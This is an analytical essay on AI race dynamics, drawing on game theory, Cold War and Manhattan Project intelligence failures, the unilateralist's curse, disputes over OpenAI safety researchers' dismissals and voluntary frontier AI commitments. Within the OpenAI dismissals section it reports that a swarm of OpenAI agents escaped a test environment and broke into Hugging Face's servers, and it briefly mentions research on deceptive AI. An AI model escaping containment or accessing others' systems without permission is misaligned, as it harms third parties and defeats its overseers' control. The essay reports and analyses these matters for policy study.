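Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see the danger as greater, citing open letters, opinion polls and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's 2023 AI summit. This evidence shows that concern has grown, but it is little help in judging whether a government would put C at 1 or at 10. Two of the seven researchers belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned to prohibit superintelligence.

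*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) starts from the beliefs of people who want to race. If superintelligence could overpower a nuclear-armed state, that state would have reason to attack the data centres before the project was finished. A machine that powerful would also be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it, and whoever did control it could overthrow their own government. Spying further complicates the decision to race, because a project that leaks will lose its lead, but preventing leaks gives rivals more reason to attack.

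They conclude that states are in a trust dilemma, another name for the coordination game. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. A state therefore does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will too.

The danger of war is perhaps the least certain part of the argument. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think an AI race would make war more likely, but find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that still looks harmless. They think an attack would be more likely if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

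Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start with the prisoner's dilemma that advocates of racing have in mind and change its payoffs in three steps. In the original game, each state gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They first lower the payoff from a mutual race to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe, but racing is still the better choice whatever the rival does. Second, they lower the payoff from racing alone to 3, because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage. Third, they raise the payoff from mutual restraint to 5, because states could use the time to cooperate on safety.

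The last step matters most because it is the one that makes holding back strictly better than racing when the rival holds back. It also assumes that cooperation will succeed to some extent, which is part of what the two sides disagree about. With the final payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one in three chance that its rival will. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to take only the ranking of the payoffs seriously, but the ranking alone isn't enough to work out how likely the rival's restraint must be.

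They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race whatever happens. They consider that scenario unrealistic, and argue that racing may provoke a rival that would otherwise have held back. In 2025 they saw little evidence that China was racing to build artificial general intelligence, and Rendall and colleagues made a similar judgement about superintelligence in October 2026. The two judgements aren't independent, because Dung co-wrote both papers, as well as the one by Roussel and colleagues.

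### The case for keeping a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence to bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and thought China could still build it first. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, AI that can do any remote job takes over AI research, and superintelligence follows about a year later, then speeds up every field of science and technology, including military ones.

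If he is right, a state that comes second could stay behind permanently. The usual threat of retaliation would do little to deter a state from breaking an agreement if it expected to win, because the others could not hurt it afterwards. This is a serious objection to relying on repeated dealings between governments. It is strongest when the rival already rules without elections or free courts, because its victory might spread that system everywhere.

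A lead may also be the best protection against an accident. The chapter has a section headed "Maintaining a healthy lead will be decisive for safety", according to a reading list from Aalborg University. A country that is two years ahead can spend a year on testing, which a two-week lead wouldn't allow. Some formal models support this. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader takes more precautions the further ahead it is, provided every team's capability is known. In the moratorium model, the leader will sometimes pause even while its rival races.

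Advocates add that slowing down may improve safety less than it seems to, because researchers need powerful models to study and to help with their research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if development goes half as fast, researchers have twice as long with each generation of models. They also point out that better alignment, meaning AI that does what its makers intend, would not by itself prevent a war or stop a government from misusing AI.

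The wish to win is at least as strong in 2026. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying in September, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They also quote Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as favouring measures that speed up American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals. Some who want to win also acknowledge the danger. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, argues that the free world must both win the race and avert the existential risks that would remain for the winner.

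A lead improves safety only if the leader can keep it and is willing to use the extra time to make AI safer. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, AI companies can't currently stop a determined state from stealing their models, and Aschenbrenner himself thought such theft would make most American safety work irrelevant. He wanted the government to take over the leading labs. Dubach notes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that this plan depends on AI remaining controllable, which research on deceptive AI behaviour has made less certain. Dubach also notes that the United States has since loosened export controls, whereas Aschenbrenner expected it to tighten security.

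A country can also try to stay ahead without racing to superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a general technological lead, which the United States has long sought, from a crash programme to build one particular system. Export controls on chips could preserve the lead while an agreement ruled out crash programmes, although a rival might see the controls as unfriendly.

### What each side has to believe

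Roussel and colleagues' formulas also apply to other levels of danger. The table shows how large C must be for restraint to make sense when the states are evenly matched and losing is worth 0.

| Chance of catastrophe if the winner raced | C needed if the rival also pauses | C needed if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 50% | 0 | 73 |

Someone who would race even against a rival that paused must believe that catastrophe is fairly unlikely or that defeat would be nearly as bad. A person who regards permanent foreign rule as no better than extinction has C = 0 and should want to race if the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent. Even that person gains nothing by racing against a rival that pauses if the chance is 50 percent.

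At least in this model, the case for pausing alone gets weaker as the danger grows. Cutting more corners increases both speed and danger, so a state that pauses will almost certainly lose the race, and its rival will create the same danger anyway. Tan describes this effect. People who think the danger is very great therefore have a strong case for mutual restraint but, on these assumptions, a weak one for unilateral restraint.

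The value of winning matters in a similar way. If losing to a safe rival were worth 0.3 instead of 0, a mutual pause at a 15 percent risk would require a C of only about 0.8. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. If so, a state that came second could still defend itself, so states would have less reason to race.

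Two people can agree about all this and still disagree about whether to race. In another example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control, so it builds it. To hold back, it would have to be more than 90 percent confident that China would too, compared with 11 percent under Katzke and Futerman's other payoffs.

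## What rivals know about each other

A government can seldom be 90 percent confident that a rival is holding back. It has to judge by the rival's weapons, budgets and speeches, which may look much the same whether the rival is frightened or planning an attack. Before the First World War, Britain needed a fleet large enough to protect its shipping, but a fleet that size could also raid Germany's coast, stop its trade and cut off its colonies. When Germany built a powerful navy, the British feared an invasion.

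John Herz named this problem the security dilemma in 1950. Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, describes it as a situation in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. A government that knows its own intentions are peaceful tends to assume that its rival knows this too, so if the rival objects to its weapons, it concludes that the rival has hostile plans. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memo about building a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo favoured building after comparing what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, but it did not mention the possibility that neither would.

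Governments can also make the opposite mistake. In the 1930s British leaders were so aware of how fear had led to the First World War that they treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances, a policy that Jervis says "helped destroy Europe". A government can understand the security dilemma and still misjudge which kind of rival it has.

### The German atomic bomb

In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who headed the atomic laboratory at the University of Chicago, warned that Germany might drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones were due. Compton had no intelligence about German work, according to *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015), and assumed that German physicists knew what the Americans knew. The Germans did know that a bomb was possible, but they thought it would be harder and riskier to build than the Americans did. That same month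 Hitler decided against a crash programme because his advisers expected it to take three or four years.

German physicists made the reverse error. *Bomb Apologetics* (Bernstein and Cassidy, 1995) describes how ten of them, interned in England, believed they were far ahead of the Allies until they heard about Hiroshima.

By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that Germany's atomic bomb programme was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, replied in January 1944 that he couldn't treat this conclusion as final while reports about German raw materials remained unexplained. In November 1944 an Allied scientific mission found documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no atomic weapons. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, later pointed out that the discovery came eight months before the first American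 test, according to the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*.

The Manhattan Project continued anyway. Wellerstein found only one scientist, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat, who left Los Alamos once the German threat had gone. In his *Rotblat Account*, colleagues most often said they stayed because they were curious whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. Rotblat also recalled Groves saying at dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets.

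In *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022), Belfield and Ruhl call this a mistaken sprint. They think the scientists were right to push for a bomb in 1942 given how little they knew, but argue that better intelligence that year could have delayed nuclear weapons and freed money for the rest of the war effort. The timing seems crucial, because good information in 1942 might have changed the decision to build, but by late 1944 the project had a huge workforce, a nearly finished bomb and other possible targets.

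### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and two months later it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That December, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 operational ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). The agencies later lowered their forecasts, but not by nearly enough. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975) compares the February 1960 forecast with what analysts eventually established.

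| Soviet ICBM launchers | Actual number | Agencies' forecast | Air Force's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

Some of the error came from Soviet bluffing. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said his country had begun mass-producing ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted the claim. They also saw continued tests of the first Soviet ICBM and assumed the Soviets would deploy it widely. But Soviet leaders had apparently decided around 1958 to build only a few of these cumbersome missiles and wait for a better one.

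Analysts looked at about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the test range. But like Groves, they decided that a lack of evidence didn't mean there were no weapons. An empty search is stronger evidence when it covers more ground. If the Soviets had put 140 launchers in groups of eight, there would have been about 18 sites. If those were scattered at random, a search of a tenth of the likely territory would miss all of them 15 percent of the time, and a search of half would miss them all about four times in a million.

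American satellites began photographing the Soviet Union in August 1960. The following spring Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, told them that the missile gap was a hoax. The intelligence estimate of September 1961, published in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), claimed good coverage of more than half the territory likely to contain missiles and put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. Air Force intelligence still thought there were about 50. The United States had about 40 ICBMs of its own.

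Belfield and Ruhl blame the scare for speeding up the arrival of ICBMs, which leave a president only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. But the scare can't explain the whole build-up. The United States had more than 1,000 ICBMs by 1965, so it added about 96 percent of that force after learning it was ahead, although it may have ordered many of those missiles before then. The same estimate also counted 250 to 300 Soviet medium-range launchers, most of them within range of America's European allies. War on the Rocks, a website on defence policy, describes three Cold War studies prompted by concern that American planners had gone wrong by seeing arms policy as a series of reactions to the other side.

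### A weapons programme that nobody could see

Outsiders largely missed the danger of the Soviet biological weapons programme. The United States gave up its own biological weapons in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned them but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly expanded its programme. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the work took place in closed cities that most maps left out and ordinary Soviet citizens couldn't enter. Soviet biologists said they put progress ahead of safety partly because they feared the Americans would catch up.

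In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people, though Emery-Xu and colleagues put the toll at more than 100. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government admitted the military's role only in 1992. The United States had kept its promise to give up biological weapons while the Soviet Union broke its own, but neither government had a reliable way to tell whether the other was complying.

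### When knowing a rival's strength makes a race safer

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues keep most of that model but add luck. If one of two states leads by g, after subtracting each one's safety level from its capability, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−dg))

where d measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52 percent chance of winning if d is 1, and a 73 percent chance if d is 10.

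Suppose two states know that they are equally capable, and each thinks losing would be as bad as a disaster. If one lowers its safety level, s, by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by dε/4. Winning is worth s to it, so it gains dεs/4. But it would have won half the time anyway, and its technology is now more dangerous in those cases, which costs it ε/2. The gain and the cost balance when

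s = 2/d

and if this comes to more than 1, both states choose complete safety. Solving the model for states that know one is ahead gives the following risks of disaster.

| Known gap in capability | d = 3 | d = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 58% |
| 1 | 12% | 18% |

A large gap in capability makes the race safer when both states know about it, because the leader can be careful without losing its lead and the state behind seldom wins. If each state knows only its own capability, a weak one can't tell how far behind it is, so it cuts safety in the hope that its rival is weak too. But two strong states have less reason to cut safety if they don't know they are close.

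The balance between these effects depends on d, which sets how much a lead matters relative to luck. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, where capabilities vary between 0 and 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when d is below about 6, and more dangerous above it. When d is low, luck matters a lot, so cutting corners gains a state little, and states that can see the gap become much more careful. When d is high, even a small lead is decisive, and two states that know they are close will give up nearly all their safety to get ahead.

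A race may become more decisive as the technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942, American officials could forecast fairly accurately when they would have a bomb. Information that reduces the danger early in a race could therefore increase it near the end.

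To match the model to history, Emery-Xu and colleagues contrast the ICBM race, where secrecy hid a large gap, with the space race, where Sputnik publicly revealed a small one. They also suggest that South Africa avoided a race by building its nuclear weapons in secret. There is only one case for each combination, so these cases illustrate the model more than they test it. The ICBM race also fits less well, because the state that thought it was behind was well ahead.

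Some have suggested that the Soviet Union might have prevented the ICBM race by credibly revealing its capabilities. But this would have meant admitting that it had only four launchers, and Khrushchev was boasting because he had so few. The weaker side may refuse to disclose its strength even when the truth would calm its rival.

### Seeing what a rival does

Each state in these models chooses its safety level only once. Information lets it judge how much it could gain by cutting corners, but it has no later chance to reward a careful rival or retaliate against a reckless one. This is why openness can be dangerous in these models, while it helps to sustain restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms.

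The prisoner's dilemma from the first section shows how. Both countries get 1 if both act, and a country that stops acting gets 2 while the other carries on. Suppose that after each round there is a 90 percent chance of another, and each country acts until it sees the other stop. A cheat then gets 2 a round until its rival notices, and nothing afterwards. If noticing takes k rounds, honesty is the better choice as long as

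0.9^k > 1/2

which holds for up to six rounds. If the rival takes seven rounds or more to notice, cheating pays. Neither country needs to know how strong the other is. It needs to know what the other has done, and soon enough to respond.

Jervis makes a similar case for inspections and for splitting a large deal into small ones. In the first section's coordination game, a country that acts alone loses 3 units, and it needs to be 75 percent sure that its partner will act too. If the countries divide the action into ten equal steps and stop as soon as one of them fails to act, a country can lose at most 0.3 units on the first step. If untrustworthy partners always fail to act on that step, the country needs to be only about 23 percent sure. But a cheat could wait until a later step, and Jervis acknowledges that even perfect inspection can't rule out a change of intentions.

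Strength and conduct aren't always separate, since comparing photographs of a missile base taken a year apart shows both how strong a rival is and what it has been doing. States may also need to know how far ahead or behind they are before they can strike a deal. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the state that is behind gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being first are high, whether such a pact can prevent a race depends on the size of the lead.

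### Models that AI companies have not released

An AI company that judges a rival by its public products is relying on outdated information, because the rival's newest models are still internal. It may believe the rival has an unreleased model that doesn't exist, as American analysts believed in Soviet missiles that didn't exist. It may also assume, as Compton did, that its rivals have already discovered whatever it has. Satellite images eventually made it possible to count missile launchers, but they can't show what an AI model is able to do.

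Belfield and Ruhl cite the AI expert Missy Cummings, who warns that AI advances are fairly easy to fake and that other countries could spend heavily trying to match faked ones. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* adds that what one side considers a reasonable hedge can look like aggression to the other.

Underestimating a rival's progress can be as risky as overestimating it. In 2023, Emery-Xu and colleagues used language models as an example of technological hype, citing experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. Progress since then has been much faster than that forecast implied.

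A disclosure rule could require companies to publish test results for their unreleased models. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues' results, this would help if luck still mattered a great deal or one company was far behind, but it could make a close race worse. Publishing the research itself, by contrast, would let rivals use it to catch up, which is how full publication slows the labs in Gan's model.

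Alternatively, companies could report in confidence to an outside evaluator, who would tell rivals only whether each company was keeping to an agreed limit. This would show their conduct without ranking the companies by capability. The companies would have to agree on the limit, and all of them would have to trust the evaluator. Announcing that a company had paused at a danger level would still reveal roughly how advanced its model was.

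Either kind of rule would work better if companies had to start reporting when they first used a model internally. If companies used their models for six months before releasing them, a rule that applied only at release could give a company that cheated a six-month head start. It would also miss accidents during those months, including accidents at companies that never win the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when the eventual loser can also cause a disaster, both sides take less care, because each side's own caution does less to protect it.

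## When people cannot agree on what the danger is

Competitors who can see what each lab has built may still disagree about whether it is dangerous. Even two countries that are equally worried may both fail to act if they don't tell each other, because a country in the first section's coordination game acts only if it is at least 75 percent sure that its neighbour will.

### Knowing, and knowing that others know

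A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*, students each arrive in class knowing that the instructor will be late, but this isn't common knowledge because each may think that nobody else knows. According to the same article, David Hume argued in 1740 that people can't coordinate without knowing what behaviour to expect from one another, and David Lewis gave the first explicit analysis of common knowledge in 1969.

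In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe argues that public ceremonies help people coordinate because everyone present can see that everyone else is watching. Similarly, governments that hear a warning together at a summit know that the others have heard it, which they would not learn from separate confidential briefings.

The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1989 that private messages may not be enough for two parties to coordinate. Suppose country A discovers a danger and its computer emails country B. B's computer confirms, A's confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1 percent chance of being lost. If B hears nothing, it assumes there is no danger and does nothing. If A gets no confirmation, either its warning or B's reply was lost. The warning is slightly more likely to be the lost message, because B could reply only if the warning arrived.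 A is therefore less than 50 percent sure that B will act, so it does nothing. The same reasoning applies to whichever country is waiting for the next message, so neither acts even after a hundred emails.

Most people would act after two or three confirmations. The result also depends on the replies being automatic, because countries that choose whether to reply can settle on acting after a single confirmation. Strict common knowledge is nearly impossible in a large society, but in practice it is enough for each country to be fairly confident that the others see the danger and are similarly confident about each other.

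People often don't know how willing others are to help reduce a risk. Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2024), in *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action*, surveyed almost 130,000 people in 125 countries. Sixty-nine percent said they would give 1 percent of their income to fight global warming, but on average they thought only 43 percent of people in their country would. Some of the gap may come from people promising more than they would give.

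### Doubt for sale

Some companies have worked to prevent agreement. In December 1953, after experiments showed that cigarette tar caused tumours in mice, the heads of the main American tobacco companies met and planned a joint campaign to question the evidence. An executive at one of the companies wrote in 1969 that "doubt is our product." In 2006 an American federal judge ruled that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about smoking.

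Exxon's own scientists predicted global warming well. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compares the forecasts those scientists recorded between 1977 and 2003 with what happened. Between 63 and 83 percent of the forecasts were accurate, depending on the test, and on average they predicted 0.2°C of warming per decade. In public, the company stressed how uncertain the science was, though it denies misleading anyone.

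A campaign like this doesn't have to persuade people that a danger is imaginary. In the chip game with a known threshold, an equal share costs €6. A player who buys nothing gives up €0.75 in ordinary benefits, and €15 more if the catastrophe is real. If the players think it is real with probability q, an equal share is worth buying as long as

0.75 + 15q > 6

or q is above 35 percent. Cutting q from 95 to 40 percent would change nothing, but cutting it from 40 to 30 would end cooperation. Even a player who is 90 percent sure may stop buying if he suspects that another player has fallen below 35, since he can't make up a whole missing share by himself.

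It's hard to say how much delay such campaigns have caused. Countries also had reasons to free ride on one another's emissions cuts, and emissions kept rising after nearly every government had accepted the science.

### When people distrust the source

A true warning can also fail because people don't trust whoever gives it. *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "epistemic security" for a society's ability to protect the ways it produces, spreads and judges reliable information. Besides lies, the paper describes how people have far more information than attention, can easily find groups that distrust outsiders, and struggle to tell which sources are trustworthy.

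*Partisan differences in physical distancing are linked to health outcomes during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Gollwitzer, Martel and colleagues, 2020) used smartphone location data to compare how much American counties reduced movement and visits. Counties that had voted for Donald Trump in 2016 reduced them 14 percent less than counties that had voted for Hillary Clinton. A county's vote predicted its distancing better than its number of COVID-19 cases did.

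*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, a 2022 study of 177 countries in *The Lancet*, found fewer infections where people trusted one another and their government, while official preparedness scores had no meaningful relation to infections. If the link with trust is causal, raising every country at least to Denmark's level of trust between people would have prevented about 40 percent of infections, and doing the same for trust in government would have prevented 13 percent. That assumption is very uncertain, because trusting countries differ from others in many ways. Still, a preparedness plan that scores well may achieve little where people don't trust the officials in charge of it.

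### The OpenAI dismissals

AI companies hold much of the evidence about the dangers of AI. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later OpenAI fired safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

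OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics, and did not link the dismissals to METR. More detail emerged later that month. OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety group Redwood Research, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*. The company suspected them of leaking model designs, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

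The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied publicly that talking to METR was his job. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety committees, adds that the company was still writing its policies during the investigation. Balesni was working with other companies to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring, and says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang was accused of reading an executive's email. According to the letter, she had been given access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and, when she opened a sensitive message by accident, reported it within minutes.

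Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the messages and OpenAI's findings. But whichever side is right, the dismissals could deter other employees from speaking out, because deterrence depends on what those employees believe. Suppose there is an even chance that a lab has a serious problem, and that its staff would speak out about one 80 percent of the time. Silence then lowers an outsider's estimate of the chance from 50 to 17 percent. If fear reduces the chance of speaking out to 20 percent, silence lowers the estimate only to 44 percent. A lab without a serious problem would then find it harder to reassure anyone, including its rivals.

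People inside AI companies have the best evidence of the danger, but they may be among the least believed, and some have complained that they cannot publish freely. Fortune (2024) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described a "chilling effect" on publishing research about the risks of human-level AI. Two months later Miles Brundage left OpenAI, complaining of tighter limits on what he could publish. He also said that people often dismiss warnings from inside the industry as hype (Fortune, 2024).

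### What experts and the public believe

Openness alone might not produce agreement. Grace and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

In *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), Karger and colleagues had AI experts and forecasters with strong track records debate for months, and rewarded persuasive reasoning. The experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 percent, and the forecasters' was 0.38 percent. The debate barely narrowed the gap. The study is older than the models of 2026, so opinions may have shifted, but the participants disagreed mainly about the future, and reports of past incidents could not have settled that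 disagreement.

The public is more worried about AI than the experts are. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2025, 51 percent of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with 15 percent of AI experts. Neither figure measures belief in catastrophe, since people also worry about things such as jobs and privacy.

### The unilateralist's curse

Some evidence is itself dangerous to release, and the people who hold it may disagree about whether to do so. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. All of them want what is best for everyone, but each relies on their own judgement. If the action is harmful and each of N people has an independent chance p of mistaking it for a good one, the chance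 that somebody takes it is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If any of five people can act alone, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding to do so, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41 percent. With twenty people it is 88 percent. Whether the action happens depends on the most optimistic person, much as the winner of an auction may be the bidder who overestimated the item most. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) also draws this parallel.

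One person acting alone can create a danger for many others. In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian grazier, released some imported rabbits. Many others could have released rabbits but hadn't, and rabbits went on to strip large areas of farmland. In 1939 Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could produce an enormous explosion. He kept this to himself until war broke out, then told colleagues and set off Britain's bomb project. Vetoes create the reverse problem, because one party can block a beneficial action. If five states must all ratify a good treaty and each has an independent 10 percent chance of misjudging it, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one of them blocks it.

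Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position pool their evidence, mark down their own estimates or defer to the group. Pooling takes time, they may not know who the others are, and sharing the evidence may be the act in dispute. To mark down an estimate, a person asks how good the action would be if everyone else had judged it less favourably. Few people could calculate this for a real decision. In one of the paper's examples, where errors vary as much as the true values do, a person should act only if the benefit looks larger than 0.54 standard deviations when two people could act, and larger than 1 when four could.

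Deferring can mean obeying a law or holding a vote. If the five people in the example decide by majority vote, the harmful action goes ahead only when at least three of them are wrong, and the chance of that is 0.9 percent.

A majority vote can block a good action when most people don't see its value. If each of five people has a 30 percent chance of recognising that value, someone takes the action 83 percent of the time when each can act alone, but a majority approves it only 16 percent of the time. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among the officials with access to them. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the vote might include outsiders whom the decision affects.

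The online essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that fear, loyalty and punishment already discourage dissent, so a rule of conformity would mostly slow progress. Bostrom and colleagues concede that acting alone may have done more good than harm so far, though successes may be easier to remember. The objection is weaker where one mistake would be irreversible. A commenter on the essay recommends that people think independently but decide together whether to act. This would also keep their errors independent, which matters because a vote gives no protection if all the voters rely on the same mistaken source.

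An approved outside evaluator can give an employee with worrying evidence an option between silence and publication. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Two months later the company announced a pilot with four organisations, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics complained that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo Research, one of the four, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. This rule protects secrets, but it would discourage employees who distrust management from contacting Apollo.

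OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Apollo has six people inside the company for four months and is allowed to explain publicly the limits on their work, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Readers can then judge how much to trust a reassuring report. Anthropic had already given METR staff employee-level access in October, according to Abdullahi's *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (2026).

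### Acting without agreement

Governments and scientists have sometimes acted while the facts were still in dispute. Countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, because they didn't yet know how dangerous it was. The pause held until scientists agreed on safety guidelines at a conference the following year. By contrast, the campaign to eradicate smallpox ran short of money even though no rich country doubted that the disease was deadly.

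So agreement on the facts isn't enough, because countries would still be tempted to free ride. A country may also cite scientific doubt because that sounds better than admitting it doesn't want to pay. In that case, settling the science would remove its excuse without making it more willing to pay.

The argument that agreement is unnecessary is only partly right. Countries deciding whether to join the Montreal Protocol didn't need the same view of the chemistry, but they needed to know who else was joining, because the trade ban made membership more attractive as others signed. Similarly, experts and the public in the Pew survey disagreed widely about AI, yet 56 percent of the experts and 58 percent of the public worried more that the government would regulate it too little than too much.

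Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 percent and someone who puts it at 20 percent can agree in advance to stop if a model fails a particular test. The optimist accepts because he expects the model to pass. They don't have to agree on the size of the danger, but they have to trust whoever runs the test.

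## Voluntary restraint among competing AI developers

Companies can promise to stop at a danger level without waiting for a law. What the promise is worth depends on what it asks, who can see a breach, and what a breach costs. Suppose a company would gain $100 million by skipping tests it has promised to run, and would lose $300 million in customers and staff if people found out. With a 20 percent chance of discovery, the expected loss is $60 million, so skipping the tests pays. An inspector who raised that chance to 50 percent would raise the expected loss to $150 million, and the company would do better to keep its word. In symbols, keeping the promise pays if

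vC > G

where G is the gain from a breach, v is the chance that others see it, and C is what it costs the company if they do. Some managers will keep a promise that doesn't pay because they believe in it. But vague wording pushes v towards zero whatever they believe, because outsiders can't tell a breach from a difference of interpretation.

### The pause letter and the Seoul commitments

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted a public, verifiable pause that included every key developer, and a government moratorium if the companies didn't act quickly. No leading company announced a pause. Elon Musk signed the letter and unveiled his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later. The Future of Life Institute's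 *Statement* (2026) on a later warning from Anthropic acknowledges that the letter "was not heeded".

The March 2023 open letter calling for a pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 is a poor test of whether companies keep voluntary promises, because the companies that would have had to pause had not promised to. In April 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so for a while the company may have been doing roughly what the letter asked, though for its own reasons.

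At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed that by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, it would publish a safety framework defining the risks it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below the thresholds it set. But the companies choose their own thresholds, do most of the measuring and decide whether their safeguards are good enough. Outsiders could see that xAI had only a draft framework ready for Paris, but they would find it much harder to see that a company had crossed one of its thresholds. The commitments include no penalty for missing the deadline or crossing a threshold.

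### Promises that depend on what rivals do

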